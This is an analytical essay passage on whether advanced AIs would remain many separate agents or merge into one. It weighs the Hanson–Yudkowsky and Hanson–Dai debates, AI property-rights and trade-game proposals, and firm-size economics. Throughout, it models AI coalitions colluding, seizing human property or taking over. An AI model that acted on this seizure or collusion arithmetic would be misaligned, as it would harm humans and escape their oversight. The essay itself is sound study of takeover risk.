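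Hanson distinguished an AI's "architecture", its most basic design, from its "content", the many smaller pieces it accumulates. If AIs improve mostly by adding content, and developers share much of it, the whole industry may grow very quickly without one project racing ahead. Hanson also considered the opposite assumption, that AIs improve mostly through better architecture. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). He thought even this would be nowhere near enough for a takeover, and he had seen no sign that AI research was full of such insights.

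Yudkowsky replied that Hanson treated minds as sealed boxes that become cheaper and more numerous, and ignored what happens when a designer changes how they work inside. He argued that a better or faster mind isn't equivalent to a larger population of ordinary ones, so growth rates from human economies may be a poor guide. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees can't do what one human does, and ten thousand researchers working for a year can't replace a hundred who work for a century.

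Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about self-sufficiency. Hanson argued that futurists underrate how much every company and country depends on others. Small groups that work alone are becoming more capable, but those that trade remain far ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer does hard calculations on its own general-purpose chips, even though sending information to a distant specialist machine costs almost nothing. Hanson suggested that groups might each automate a different part of production and ship parts to one another. If he is right, a leading AI project would still need suppliers, who would share in its gains.

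The debate's most useful result may be Yudkowsky's division of possible futures into three cases. In the first, progress is so smooth that nobody can dominate even if competitors keep everything secret. In the second, one competitor will pull ahead if competitors keep their work secret, but none will if they share it. In the third, progress comes in sudden jumps, so even a project that has shared everything may make one more discovery that lets it take over. Yudkowsky put AI in the third case.

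Hanson returned to the issue in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He discussed how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in large jumps. He said that in every academic field the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have improved mostly in small steps since about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but thought it was no larger than others in 70 years of computing.

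This evidence bears mainly on the third case. It makes a sudden jump less likely, although citations measure academic credit rather than what a machine can do, and none of the inventions in the series, such as locomotives, could invent things themselves. It does little to rule out the second case, in which many small steps add up to a decisive lead because one project keeps them secret and builds on them faster. Whether that happens depends on leaks, shared suppliers and how quickly imitators catch up. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that competitors caught up with ChatGPT, which favors Hanson so far. But human researchers did that work, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a leader to pull away once AIs do the research well enough. Hanson also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The locality argument doesn't depend on that estimate, because gains could spread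 widely however soon they come.

Lasting plurality requires gains to spread between projects, unless a dominant AI chooses to create or preserve rivals. But that spread isn't sufficient. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it's much easier to show that AIs won't outrun one another than that all of them together won't outrun humans, and that the second claim was the weak point in Hanson's case. He feared growth even if it spread across many AIs, because they could monitor all their investments at once, inspect the source code of their advisers and cooperate without human institutions.

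Hanson didn't think the absence of human feelings would be a great obstacle to law. Yudkowsky had argued that an economy of truly selfish humans would fall apart or spend vastly more on policing. Hanson answered that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that such an economy might need somewhat more policing but could survive. His answer defended the stability of a world of separate agents but didn't address whether those agents would prefer to merge, a question he took up directly with Dai eleven years later.

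### The 2019 exchange with Dai

Dai published *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* partly as a reply to *Prefer Law to Values*. Hanson commented on Dai's piece, calling the claim that AI would be vastly better at coordination "implausible on its face". He said he was open to argument but would stay skeptical until he heard a good one.

Dai asked Hanson whether he had considered the specific mechanism of merging, and what he found implausible about it. Hanson had said earlier that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate quite poorly, because many other factors matter. Dai thought that most real-world coordination costs come from differences in values, and asked what the other factors were. He also argued that designers will search a wide range of possible minds and favor those that coordinate well. He allowed that designers might have to sacrifice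 some of this ability for something else they value, but he saw no specific reason to expect that, and thought it less likely the more designs they explored. Hanson didn't answer Dai's questions or respond to his argument.

Others in the discussion supplied part of the missing reply. One participant thought Hanson was about right and listed some of the conditions for cooperation. Agents must know that their values match, and each must know that the others know it. They must also know that the others are willing to cooperate, and understand what they would gain from it. This participant expected cooperation to become easier, but as a continuation of its growth over the past few centuries rather than a sudden change.

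Dai defended his view by again citing large companies, where no contract can make everyone stop shirking and infighting. He also cited academics, who chase publications instead of working on the most important problems because a university can enforce a deal to reward papers but not one to reward importance.

The company example supports Dai's argument well, since people who shared the firm's aims would stop shirking. The academic example supports it less well. Researchers who cared only about the progress of science would still disagree about which problems mattered most, and a university that wanted to reward important work would first have to identify it. Part of the problem is missing knowledge, which would remain even if every researcher had the same values.

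*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, a post on LessWrong, gives a simpler example. A car dealership's marketing department advertises particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones, so they are confused when customers call about them. Everybody wants to sell the cars and nobody is hiding anything, but the two departments sit apart and rarely talk. Even if they talked more, someone would have to put the information in a form the salespeople could use. Copies of a single AI, or the parts of a merged agent, could make the same mistake if each knew different things. They would be honest with each other, but they would still have to work out which messages were worth sending.

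One example can't show that information problems are more common than conflicts of interest, so it doesn't refute Dai's "most". The example does support Hanson's narrower statement, which nothing Dai offered contradicts. In essays on the disadvantages of size, Hanson argues more broadly that coordination takes more resources as an organization grows.

Dai had the stronger argument on whether AIs will coordinate better than humans. Hanson's "implausible on its face" is a first impression, and he didn't explain why the experience of human organizations should limit minds that designers choose. His earlier writing also makes his skepticism look too strong. In 2008 he wrote that AIs might buy and sell parts of their minds, and might reveal their inner workings to prove that they were being honest or would keep a commitment. He warned that this could move self-deception back to an earlier stage,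 where a mind forms its beliefs, and suggested recording where each belief came from as a remedy. These tools are very close to what Dai's AIs would use to check a successor.

Dai's argument about possible minds is still weaker than it looks, because it depends on what designers want. Another participant pointed out that humans have bodies, which make them easy to identify and punish, while a program that can copy itself anywhere might break an agreement and disappear. Dai thought his answer to Hanson covered this too, since designers can look for minds without this problem. But a company worried that its AI will collude with a rival's AI might instead look for a system that is bad at making secret deals. That choice puts the company at a competitive disadvantage only if good coordinators gain more from working together than the company would lose if its AI betrayed it.

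Hanson and Dai also never estimated whether mergers or contracts would benefit more if AIs could prove their intentions, and that comparison decides whether AIs merge. Such an AI would be a better partner in founding a merged AI, but also a better treaty partner. Hanson's world of contracts would therefore benefit too, perhaps as much as Dai's mergers would.

### What Hanson expects and what he wants

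Hanson and Yudkowsky wanted very different futures, so their forecasts are easy to mistake for wishes. Yudkowsky called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He feared that agents able to attack each other would waste huge resources on defense, and that competing colonists would burn up the resources of space racing to claim more. He hoped that, if no AI could take over suddenly, emulated humans would set up a shared constitution under majority control.

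Hanson didn't share this horror. When Yudkowsky remarked that Hanson seemed calm about values changing over time, Hanson said it didn't seem terrible to him that ems would be only mildly upset by death because many recent copies of them live on. But he said he was describing the universe "as it is", not his ideal. He even agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind. He worried that somebody might have to fight a war to create it, and he thought that merely announcing a plan for an AI to take over the world could provoke a conflict.

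His advice about AI still depends on his forecasts. In *AI as Software Broad Analysis*, a research proposal to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety work, Hanson (2015) argued that solutions should depend on context. He agreed that people prefer robust solutions, but pointed out that robustness can be expensive.

*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) argues that most work on AI risk can wait, because people will know more later and can invest the money in the meantime. In support, Hanson considers it quite implausible that all AGIs would naturally coordinate to merge into one system and so escape the checks that competition provides. His wording overstates Yudkowsky's claim that such agents can probably behave as one.

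When a critic described how a coalition of AIs might gradually take control, Hanson replied that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but he doubted that they would naturally unite against humans. The critic had compared humans among AIs to horses among humans. Hanson objected that horses didn't build humans, and that humans didn't begin as servants in a society of horses. AIs that work for different owners do have ties to humans, which is a reason to doubt that all AIs would unite against all humans. It's a weaker reason to doubt that two AIs would merge if their owners were willing.

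Hanson's recent writing suggests that he doesn't simply expect plurality to last. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he argued that ancient governments ran only a small part of life because they weren't very good at running more. Governments and private organizations have both grown enormously over the last few centuries, and he thought one plausible cause was that people have become much better at governing, relative to what competition can achieve. He called this growth in the size of organizations plausibly the great change of the industrial era, and suspected that it caused many of the era's other changes.

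Hanson then considered his own invention, futarchy, a form of government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. If it worked as well as he hopes, he expected organizations to grow larger, since better governance would reduce the inefficiencies that limit their size today. Governments and nonprofits might take on more of social life, and nations might form larger alliances or even a world government. So Hanson himself describes a way for many decision-makers to become one without anybody merging utility functions.

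Hanson has mixed feelings about strong governance. He believes many cultures are drifting into habits that make them less able to survive, and he can't think of a more promising remedy than strong governance aimed at that problem. But competition weeds out bad habits, and weak governance may be a major reason there has been so much of it. A competent government with the wrong goals could suppress competition and decline faster. He expected differences between societies to help in the long run, since some would use their new power well, though the transition might be painful. A single world government would remove that safeguard, because no other society would remain to do better. He has made a related argument about large systems that rot as they age.

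This fear is a reason to want many agents, but it isn't evidence that there will be many. If anything, it is slight evidence against the forecast, because people seldom worry about the effects of something they think can't happen.

A reader asked why superintelligent AIs wouldn't also adopt highly effective governance and go wrong in the same way. Hanson answered that he separates the risks any descendants of humanity would pose from the risks specific to AI, and that he sees few AI-specific risks. But if good governance lets human organizations grow until one covers the world, it might do the same for organizations of AIs. If so, his forecast of many competing agents requires AIs to be worse at governing large systems than he hopes humans will become, or to have some other reason for keeping those systems small.

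## The case that an economy of separate AIs would be stable

Hanson's agents stay peaceful because courts and property make trading safer than fighting. This peace lasts only while nobody strong enough to break the system would profit from breaking it. Several other writers have tried to explain why nobody would in an economy of designed AIs rather than Hanson's emulated humans.

An economy of separate agents is stable if no coalition gains by leaving the shared rules the agents rely on to stay at peace, such as respecting property and keeping contracts. A coalition can be any group of agents, or a single agent. It gains if every member expects to do better outside the rules than inside them, after allowing for how everyone else would respond.

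This is stricter than a Nash equilibrium, which only rules out gains for agents acting alone. Suppose three AIs own 40 units each, and any two could overpower the third. No AI gains by attacking alone, so peace is a Nash equilibrium. But two could attack together and split the loser's 40 units, so the economy isn't stable.

Stability doesn't guarantee plurality, though. AIs could lawfully merge by contract, as companies do, until only one remained. For plurality to last, the agents must also have no good reason to merge this way. Most of the arguments below are about breaking the rules, and they count against merging only indirectly, by making separate ownership more attractive.

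### Coordination that improves by degrees

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects some AIs to become much better than humans at coordinating with each other. But he doesn't think this ability will arrive all at once or come automatically with intelligence. He expects it to increase in steps and to vary between AIs.

Barnett concludes that humans will probably hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans, and still far from perfectly. At that level, he expects agents with different goals and unequal power to settle on laws, compromise and trade, because even a powerful agent usually loses less this way than by going to war. A few AIs that cooperate unusually well would not necessarily bring down the legal system.

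One objection is that a gradual rise can still end with AIs acting as one agent, since the case for merging doesn't require perfect coordination from the start. Barnett answers that power would then also become concentrated gradually. People would see it happening and notice the harm before it became extreme, and they could then pull back.

That answer addresses what people could do rather than what AIs would do, which is the question here. It gives a reason to expect some warning, but it is a reason to expect lasting plurality only if somebody acts on the warning and succeeds.

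Gradual improvement also doesn't guarantee gradual merging, because two AIs have reason to merge only once the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose two AIs would gain 30 units by merging, the merger would cost them 100 units today, and better tools cut that cost by 10% a year. The cost would still be 31 units after eleven years, so they would stay separate until the twelfth year, when it fell to 28. If most AIs faced similar costs, most of them would merge at about the same time, after a decade in which the theory seemed to have failed.

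Barnett's claim that AIs will differ supports his argument, because AIs with different merging costs would merge in different years, and people would have warning of the later mergers from the early ones. His argument therefore depends on AIs differing a good deal. It also depends on either the cost of merging never falling below some limit or someone being able and willing to stop mergers.

### The fear of being next

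Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* builds a fuller argument on the fear Hanson relied on, that AIs who seized human property might have their own seized next. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, wants the law to let AIs earn wages and own property. AIs with savings would then lose a great deal if property became insecure.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing.

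This reasoning has the form of a repeated game, in which the same players choose again and again and can react to what happened before. Suppose that each year an AI decides whether to respect property or to help seize what humans own. Seizing brings it a one-time gain of G. Afterwards nobody trusts property rights, so the AI loses L every year. L includes what it spends on guarding its assets, the trade that no longer happens, and the yearly chance that others rob it multiplied by what it would lose. If the AI values next year's income at δ times this year's, it keeps to the rules when

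G < L × δ / (1 − δ)

With a discount factor δ of 0.95, losing 1 unit in every future year is equivalent to losing δ / (1 − δ) = 19 units now. An AI that could seize 10 units would hold back if the resulting insecurity made it lose 1 unit a year, because the total discounted loss would be 19. It would go ahead if it lost only 0.4 units a year, because the total would be 7.6.

The formula doesn't require humans to be useful. Even if humans do no work and live on the income from what they own, Assadi still expects AIs to leave them alone.

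To show how large L can be, Assadi points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized factories without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But a world war and a civil war were also wrecking the economy, and the Bolsheviks threatened almost everybody who owned anything, whereas AIs that robbed only humans would threaten a much narrower group of owners.

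Assadi discusses a closer case. In the 1830s, Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees and removed them from their land. Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust, because it gave the tribes farther west good reason to distrust American offers and made the later wars more costly. But American settlers went on buying and improving land, apparently without much fear that the government would take theirs next, so breaking the treaties did much less damage to trust among settlers than among other tribes.

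Filan raised a similar problem for AIs. They could agree to rob only those who produce nothing, and every working AI would feel safe. Assadi answered that the AIs working today will eventually stop being productive themselves. He imagined three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of ability. If the others take human property because humans are useless, the A's can foresee better AIs making them useless too, and they will want to keep their savings.

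This answer works only if AI progress continues long after it has made humans obsolete. Assadi thought that changes in fashion and in how companies are organized might also keep making old AIs obsolete, even after the science was finished, but he called that argument very speculative.

### Coalitions with nothing to fear

An agent that will never be robbed itself has less reason to refrain from robbing others. Filan described a world in which the best possible AIs make up 60% of the workforce, weaker AIs make up the other 40%, and humans do no work. The strongest AIs in that world could rob the humans without fearing the same treatment.

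Assadi replied that the weaker AIs would still be afraid. They might go on strike or demand higher wages, which could cost the strongest AIs more than they gained from the theft. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could then seize the weaker ones' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves. Human conquerors don't have this option, since the other states couldn't fill Alaska with copies of their own citizens. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy their own data centers first. He also thought small, cheap models might always suit simple, repetitive work, so the conquerors would just have to replace the ones they had removed.

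In the formula, a strike raises L and the option of copying raises G. Assadi and Filan agreed that nobody yet knows how hard it will be to protect valuable computers from sabotage, so this test is inconclusive.

The size of a coalition can also free its members from the fear of being robbed next. Suppose that any group with more than half of all resources can seize the rest, and that each seizure destroys 15% of everything through fighting and lost investment. If two of the three AIs with 40 units each rob the third, the total falls from 120 to 102, and each robber ends up with 51. Both have gained 11 units, and neither can attack the other because each has exactly half.

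With four AIs that own 30 units each, the result changes. It takes three of them to rob the fourth, which would leave the three with 34 units each. But two of those three could then rob the other, and the total would fall again, to about 87. An AI equally likely to be any of the three can expect only 29 units, less than the 30 it started with, so it refuses to join and the fourth AI is safe.

Suppose that three of the four AIs can merge. Once they do, there can't be a second robbery, because no separate members remain to rob. The merged agent takes the fourth AI's property and ends up with 102 units, or 34 for each founder's goal if it weights them equally. All three founders gain as long as merging uses up less than 12 units in total. A treaty that all three were certain to keep would have the same effect.

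The example leaves out a lot, including any bribe the fourth AI might offer. But it shows that Assadi's argument assumes merging is impossible or difficult. Robbers fear each other only while they remain separate, so if they can easily merge, the fear of being robbed next can't protect outsiders. The argument therefore can't show that AIs won't merge.

Having many agents brings a different danger, which is that one theft could set off others. Filan supposed that each AI has a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that one seizure makes others more likely. If the initial chances are independent, the probability that at least one AI makes a first seizure is 39% with 100 AIs and over 99% with 1,000. Assadi found the possibility of a chain reaction somewhat concerning. He suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system, which would help against a single AI that steals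 but not against a majority.

He also accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes so capable that it needs nobody else. Whether that happens depends partly on what economists of AI call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AIs that improve their own software could make progress accelerate, but if it's below 1, progress would slow down. Assadi thinks r is about equally likely to be above or below 1, though he calls the estimates extremely noisy. He puts the chance of such an acceleration at only 5–10%, because the AIs would have to work with a fixed supply of chips and generate all their own data.

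Assadi also argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything. In the AXRP interview he described how a nobleman persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning their country into pasture. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948. These cases support his claim that taking everything is usually wasteful. They are much weaker evidence for lasting plurality, because the defeated rulers kept land and titles but lost their independent power, and a singleton could respect property in the same way.

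### Sudden jumps in coordination

Assadi names three systems that could replace the present system of property. Only one superintelligence could own property, or only AIs, or only agents with a superhuman ability to coordinate. The third is closest to merging, since its members would be the AIs best able to act together.

Assadi doubts that any AIs will coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational agents can fail to reach a deal because of the commitment problem, or because proving their strength may mean giving away an advantage. Reading each other's code may not help much, since neural networks are hard to interpret, even for an AI that is one. The most promising solution Assadi considers is a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties design together to enforce their agreement. But one party could hide a weakness in the bot during its design, and a less sophisticated party might not be able to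 inspect it. Dai's jointly built successor has the same vulnerability.

Filan thought that coordination might improve in jumps as well as gradually. Ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but people don't trade with them because ants can't understand an offer. Language separates humans from ants, and some further ability might separate advanced AIs from humans in the same way. Filan thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already made every major advance in coordination.

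Assadi offered four replies. First, there may be no further jump. Second, large gaps already exist within a shared legal system, such as the one between Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach, and Amazon doesn't seize his stall. Third, if only some AIs make the jump, the rest will see what happens to humans and worry about themselves. Fourth, humans may be able to improve their own minds enough to keep up.

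The ice cream seller is a weaker example than it looks, because Amazon answers to courts and police it doesn't control. The example shows that a sophisticated organization will leave a simple one alone when a stronger authority protects both, but not what Amazon would do if it could replace that authority.

Assadi's point about AIs that miss the jump is stronger, but it holds only while more jumps may lie ahead, when even the best coordinators have reason to protect the AIs they have overtaken. After the last jump they no longer have that reason, and Assadi agreed that he would then have to rely on the threat of a strike.

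Filan also asked why humans don't spare pigs out of fear that AIs will one day treat humans the same way. Assadi answered that animals don't follow any rule against killing that humans would break by killing them. He added that most people have never thought about being overtaken, whereas AIs will know from the start that others will succeed them.

Assadi described merging as combining two minds into a third, or averaging two models' weights, and said he didn't know why anyone would do that. He saw much more use in simulating a possible business partner in a thousand situations to find out whether the partner would cheat.

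The first remark does not address Dai's reason for merging, which is to reduce bargaining and enforcement. The second better supports the case for plurality, since such predictions would also make ordinary contracts safer.

### Small trades in place of one war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein similarly propose that the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They argue for this with a formal game between humanity and AIs whose goals differ from human goals.

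The opening version of the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side either ignores the other or attacks, which means trying to disable the other permanently. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

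A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because the side that broke it would leave no court to sue in. But courts can enforce small contracts. Humans might give an AI some computing power in exchange for a vaccine, and if either side failed to deliver, the other could claim damages. Salib and Goldstein give each side 3 points for every completed trade, and they can keep trading unless one side attacks.

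| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each, and the game ends | Humans 5,000, AIs 0, and the game ends |
| **Humans trade** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000, and the game ends | 3 each, and the game continues |

After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. So two sides that expect to trade for long enough have no reason to fight. Salib and Goldstein add that about twice as many real-world studies link trade with peace as with conflict.

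They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and wrongly say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that value, no number of trades is enough. A year's delay must therefore reduce the value of a gain by less than about 20% if the sides trade once a day, and by less than 0.06% if they trade once a year.

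Discounting also covers the chance that the relationship will end for some other reason, such as a third party's attack. So the argument holds only if trades are frequent or valuable, both sides expect the relationship to last, and nobody knows when it will end. If both sides knew which trade was the last, each would attack before it. Expecting that, each would want to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first trade, so the peace would fail from the start.

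Even when both sides would do best by trading, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think law matters partly because it signals which outcome to expect. They suggest giving AIs rights before AIs become dangerous, when doing so requires a sacrifice and is therefore a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

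The argument also applies only to AIs of intermediate power. Humans don't need it to control weak AIs, and an AI that could destroy humanity with almost no loss to itself, and needed nothing from it, would have no reason to trade. The argument also requires human work to remain worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think it could, even if AIs become better at every task, because an AI that spends an hour maintaining servers loses an hour it could have spent on more valuable work. Assadi's version doesn't need this condition.

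### From humans and AIs to AIs alone

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player. They suggest that this may be accurate, because copies with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker, and the first very capable AI might draw investment away from any others. So their peaceful world could contain only one AI, and their conclusion provides little evidence on whether AIs with different goals would stay separate.

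Much of the reasoning still applies between AIs, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on one player being human. Two AIs with different goals can weigh the gains from a single seizure against those from a long series of trades. They might trade far more often than humans do, which would make discounting matter less. War would also be wasteful for them, as it was for Dai's two countries, so both could do better with a peaceful split.

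Other parts carry over badly. An AI that defeats another AI can run itself on the loser's computers, whereas it couldn't run itself on the brains of defeated humans. This makes seizure more valuable, and it may leave less to trade, since the winner's copies can do the loser's work. In the game between humans and AIs, human institutions already enforce small contracts, but AIs that had outgrown those institutions would need courts that no coalition of them could overrule.

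Rapid progress is another difficulty. Salib and Goldstein discuss the danger that a declining power will attack a rising rival while it still can. They think trade can prevent this because both sides gain from it. But if new AIs keep overtaking old ones, the danger will keep returning, and trade will prevent an attack only if the older AI believes the newer one will still want to trade after it has become stronger.

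A two-player game also leaves out coalitions, which can form when there are more than two players. They matter because, as the example with four AIs shows, a group can profit from an attack that none of its members would make alone.

Finally, two AIs might be able to merge, which humans can't do. Suppose that a merged agent earns 3.2 points a round for each original AI's goal, compared with 3 from trade, and that each AI loses 500 points by merging. Without discounting, the AIs recover that loss after 2,500 rounds. With discounting, merging beats trading if δ is above 0.9996. AIs with a δ between 0.9994 and 0.9996 would trade peacefully, less patient ones would fight, and more patient ones would merge.

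These numbers are invented, and different ones would widen or close the gap. Patience makes peace attractive, but it therefore supports lasting plurality only if a merged agent has little or no advantage in each round. That depends on whether coordinating one large system takes fewer resources than coordinating many separate ones.

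## Whether one merged system costs less to coordinate than many

Even if all parts of a merged agent wanted the same thing, they would still have to divide the work, pass on instructions and find out what the others know. Dai's argument that one AGI could run a whole economy assumes that these tasks don't become much harder as a system grows. Economists have debated this issue in companies since the 1930s, and researchers have recently begun to measure it in teams of AI agents.

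### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate people through prices. He answered that using a market costs something. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate and draw up contracts, and a manager who can tell an employee what to do avoids some of this. But management costs something too, and Coase expected the cost of managing each additional task to rise as a firm grew. He concluded that a firm expands until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

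Suppose each part a carmaker buys costs it $6 a year in haggling and paperwork. Supervising the parts it makes itself costs $1 a year for the first part, $2 for the second, $3 for the third, and so on, because its managers have more to keep track of. The carmaker will make six parts and buy the rest. Supervising the six costs $21 a year, while the haggling and paperwork to buy them would cost $36, so it saves $15.

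The carmaker stops at six parts only because each additional part costs more to supervise. If every part cost $1 to supervise, no matter how many it made, it would make all of them. The prediction that AIs will merge into a single agent therefore holds only if internal costs stay below the cost of contracts at every size, up to the whole economy.

### A dozen firms or a dozen divisions

The economist Oliver Williamson asked why the cost of management should rise at all as a firm grows. A large firm could let its parts run exactly as independent companies do and intervene only where that would help. This is the classical argument for always merging, applied to companies. Since large firms haven't absorbed the whole economy, something must prevent them from working this way.

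In *Whence Scale Diseconomies*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson illustrated the puzzle by imagining a dozen public companies, each with its own chief executive, board and investors. Each company publishes accounts and ties its chief executive's pay to performance. He then imagined the same businesses as divisions of one firm. The firm keeps the same accounts for each division, pays each manager on the same terms, and issues a separate stock for each division so that investors can bet on it alone. Its chief executive mostly lets the divisions run themselves.

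Dai later used this picture of divisions to answer Shah, but Hanson had presented it as a puzzle. Hanson thought profit figures suggested that the largest firms are usually too big and would do better if they split up, and he wanted to know why they don't imitate a dozen small firms.

Hanson considered whether large firms can't or won't reproduce what separation provides. Perhaps they can't because outsiders respect a division manager less than a chief executive, so the best people don't want the job. Or perhaps they could but won't, because a chief executive who left the divisions alone would have little to do and would plausibly deserve less pay than the people running them. Chief executives who want higher pay therefore have a reason to interfere more than is good for the firm. Hanson found the second explanation more plausible.

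If he is right, his explanation strengthens the case for merging. A merged AI has no salary to justify and needn't care about status, so it could leave its parts alone whenever that worked best. The "can't" answers are harder for it to escape. A division's stock price is useful because it comes from outsiders who lose money when they misjudge the division, and an agent that owned everything would have no outsiders to consult. The economist Arnold Kling suggested to Hanson that a big company that decentralizes also can't control the risks each unit takes. His example was AIG, the insurance group that the US government rescued in 2008 after one of its units made disastrous bets.

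Hanson also listed four reasons Williamson gave for why large firms do worse. Senior managers are less accountable to shareholders and to the people below them. Large firms struggle to offer strong bonuses, partly because a big bonus for an employee may threaten the managers above. Employees find it hard to understand the purpose of the firm's activities. And information becomes distorted as it passes between layers of management.

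Accountability and bonuses matter mainly because employees' aims differ from the firm's. They would matter much less in a system whose parts all shared one goal. A merged system might not be able to keep its delegates that loyal, and even if it could, misunderstanding and distortion would remain.

### What gets lost between layers

In Williamson's 1967 model of control loss in hierarchies, subordinates at each layer carry out only a fraction of what their superior intended, and these fractions multiply from layer to layer.

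Suppose a million workers report to supervisors in groups of ten. They need 100,000 supervisors, who need 10,000 of their own, and so on through 1,000, 100 and 10 up to a single head, which makes six layers. If 95% of the head's intent survives each layer, about 74% (0.95⁶) reaches the workers. If 99.9% survives each layer, about 99.4% reaches them.

The model also estimates how much useful work merging loses. If ten organizations each have 100,000 workers and five layers, about 77% of each head's intent reaches the workers. Putting all ten under one head adds a sixth layer and lowers this to 74%. The merged organization loses 5% of its useful work every year, so it has to gain slightly more than 5% from working together to break even. If each layer passed on 99.9% of the intent, it would need a gain of only 0.1%.

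People who disagree about whether AIs would merge are often disagreeing about this fraction. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give three reasons to expect AIs to do better than human organizations. AI agents can exchange information very quickly, they may be copies of one model and so less likely to work against each other, and a coordinating agent could in principle deal with every other agent directly.

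Faster communication and shared aims would raise the fraction of the head's intent that each layer passes on, and direct contact would reduce the number of layers. If each manager could direct 1,000 agents instead of ten, a million agents would need only two layers, and about 90% of the head's intent would reach them even if each layer passed on 95%.

But direct contact takes computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for comparing teams of AI agents with single agents fairly, calculated how much a debate costs when every agent reads every other agent's previous answer. If K agents debate for T rounds, the debate uses as many tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) as the following number of independent answers:

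K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the share of the tokens in an ordinary answer that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and an r of 0.5, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 independent answers. With ten agents, it uses as many as 65. Doubling the team more than triples the token use because the number of pairs of agents grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. A hierarchy avoids this by sending messages only up and down, but each message may lose information on the way.

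A hierarchy probably loses more information in reports than in orders. The head can send the same text to a million agents, and if they are machines, they can all read the original instead of a supervisor's summary. But if each of a million workers writes one page a day and each supervisor condenses ten pages into one, the head reads a ten-page summary of a million pages. A machine head might be able to read far more, but every page takes computing, and it would still have to work out which pages matter for which decision.

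### Knowledge that stays where it is

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people and no central authority can collect it all (summarized in Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Economy of Minds*). He thought this made central planning fail even when planners meant well. Prices let people act on the scattered knowledge anyway. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and users everywhere economize on it without having to know what happened.

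Tomašev and colleagues base their economic case for many agents on dispersed knowledge and scarcity. The most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. The researchers expect this demand to support countless specialized agents, along with software that sends each task to a suitable one. They suggest that general intelligence may appear in such a network before any single model has it, and they think the network would serve people's needs far more efficiently than one central model could.

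They concede that central control may waste less among AIs than among humans, which weakens the argument from Hayek. Some of the dispersed knowledge he describes is hard to pass on because people can't put it into words or don't think to mention it. A copy of an AI could hand over its complete records, although another part of the system would still have to spend resources reading them.

The argument from scarcity is a sound reason to have many models, but a single owner can have them all. To save resources on translation, a merged agent would build or buy a small translation model, as a company buys vans as well as trucks. Plurality requires agents with different goals and their own resources, which specialization does not guarantee. Also, Tomašev and colleagues describe how general AI might first arise from weaker systems, which is weak evidence of what very capable agents would do later.

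Distance also limits a single mind. Light takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. A mind on Earth that asked its part on Mars a question would wait at least 6 minutes for the answer, and sometimes about 45. If it thought 1,000 times faster than a human, as Hanson's typical em does, the wait would feel like four days to a month, so the part on Mars would have to make most of its own decisions.

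Separate agents on Earth and Mars would wait as long for each other's replies when bargaining as the parts of a merged system would when coordinating, so the delay is not an argument against merging. Distance favors local decisions whether or not the two sides share a goal.

### A market inside one system

Qi and colleagues tested whether Hayek's mechanism works for AI agents. In their system, agents with limited abilities take turns working on a task. At each step, those that judge they can help bid in an auction for the next turn. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent acting when the task succeeds collects the reward.

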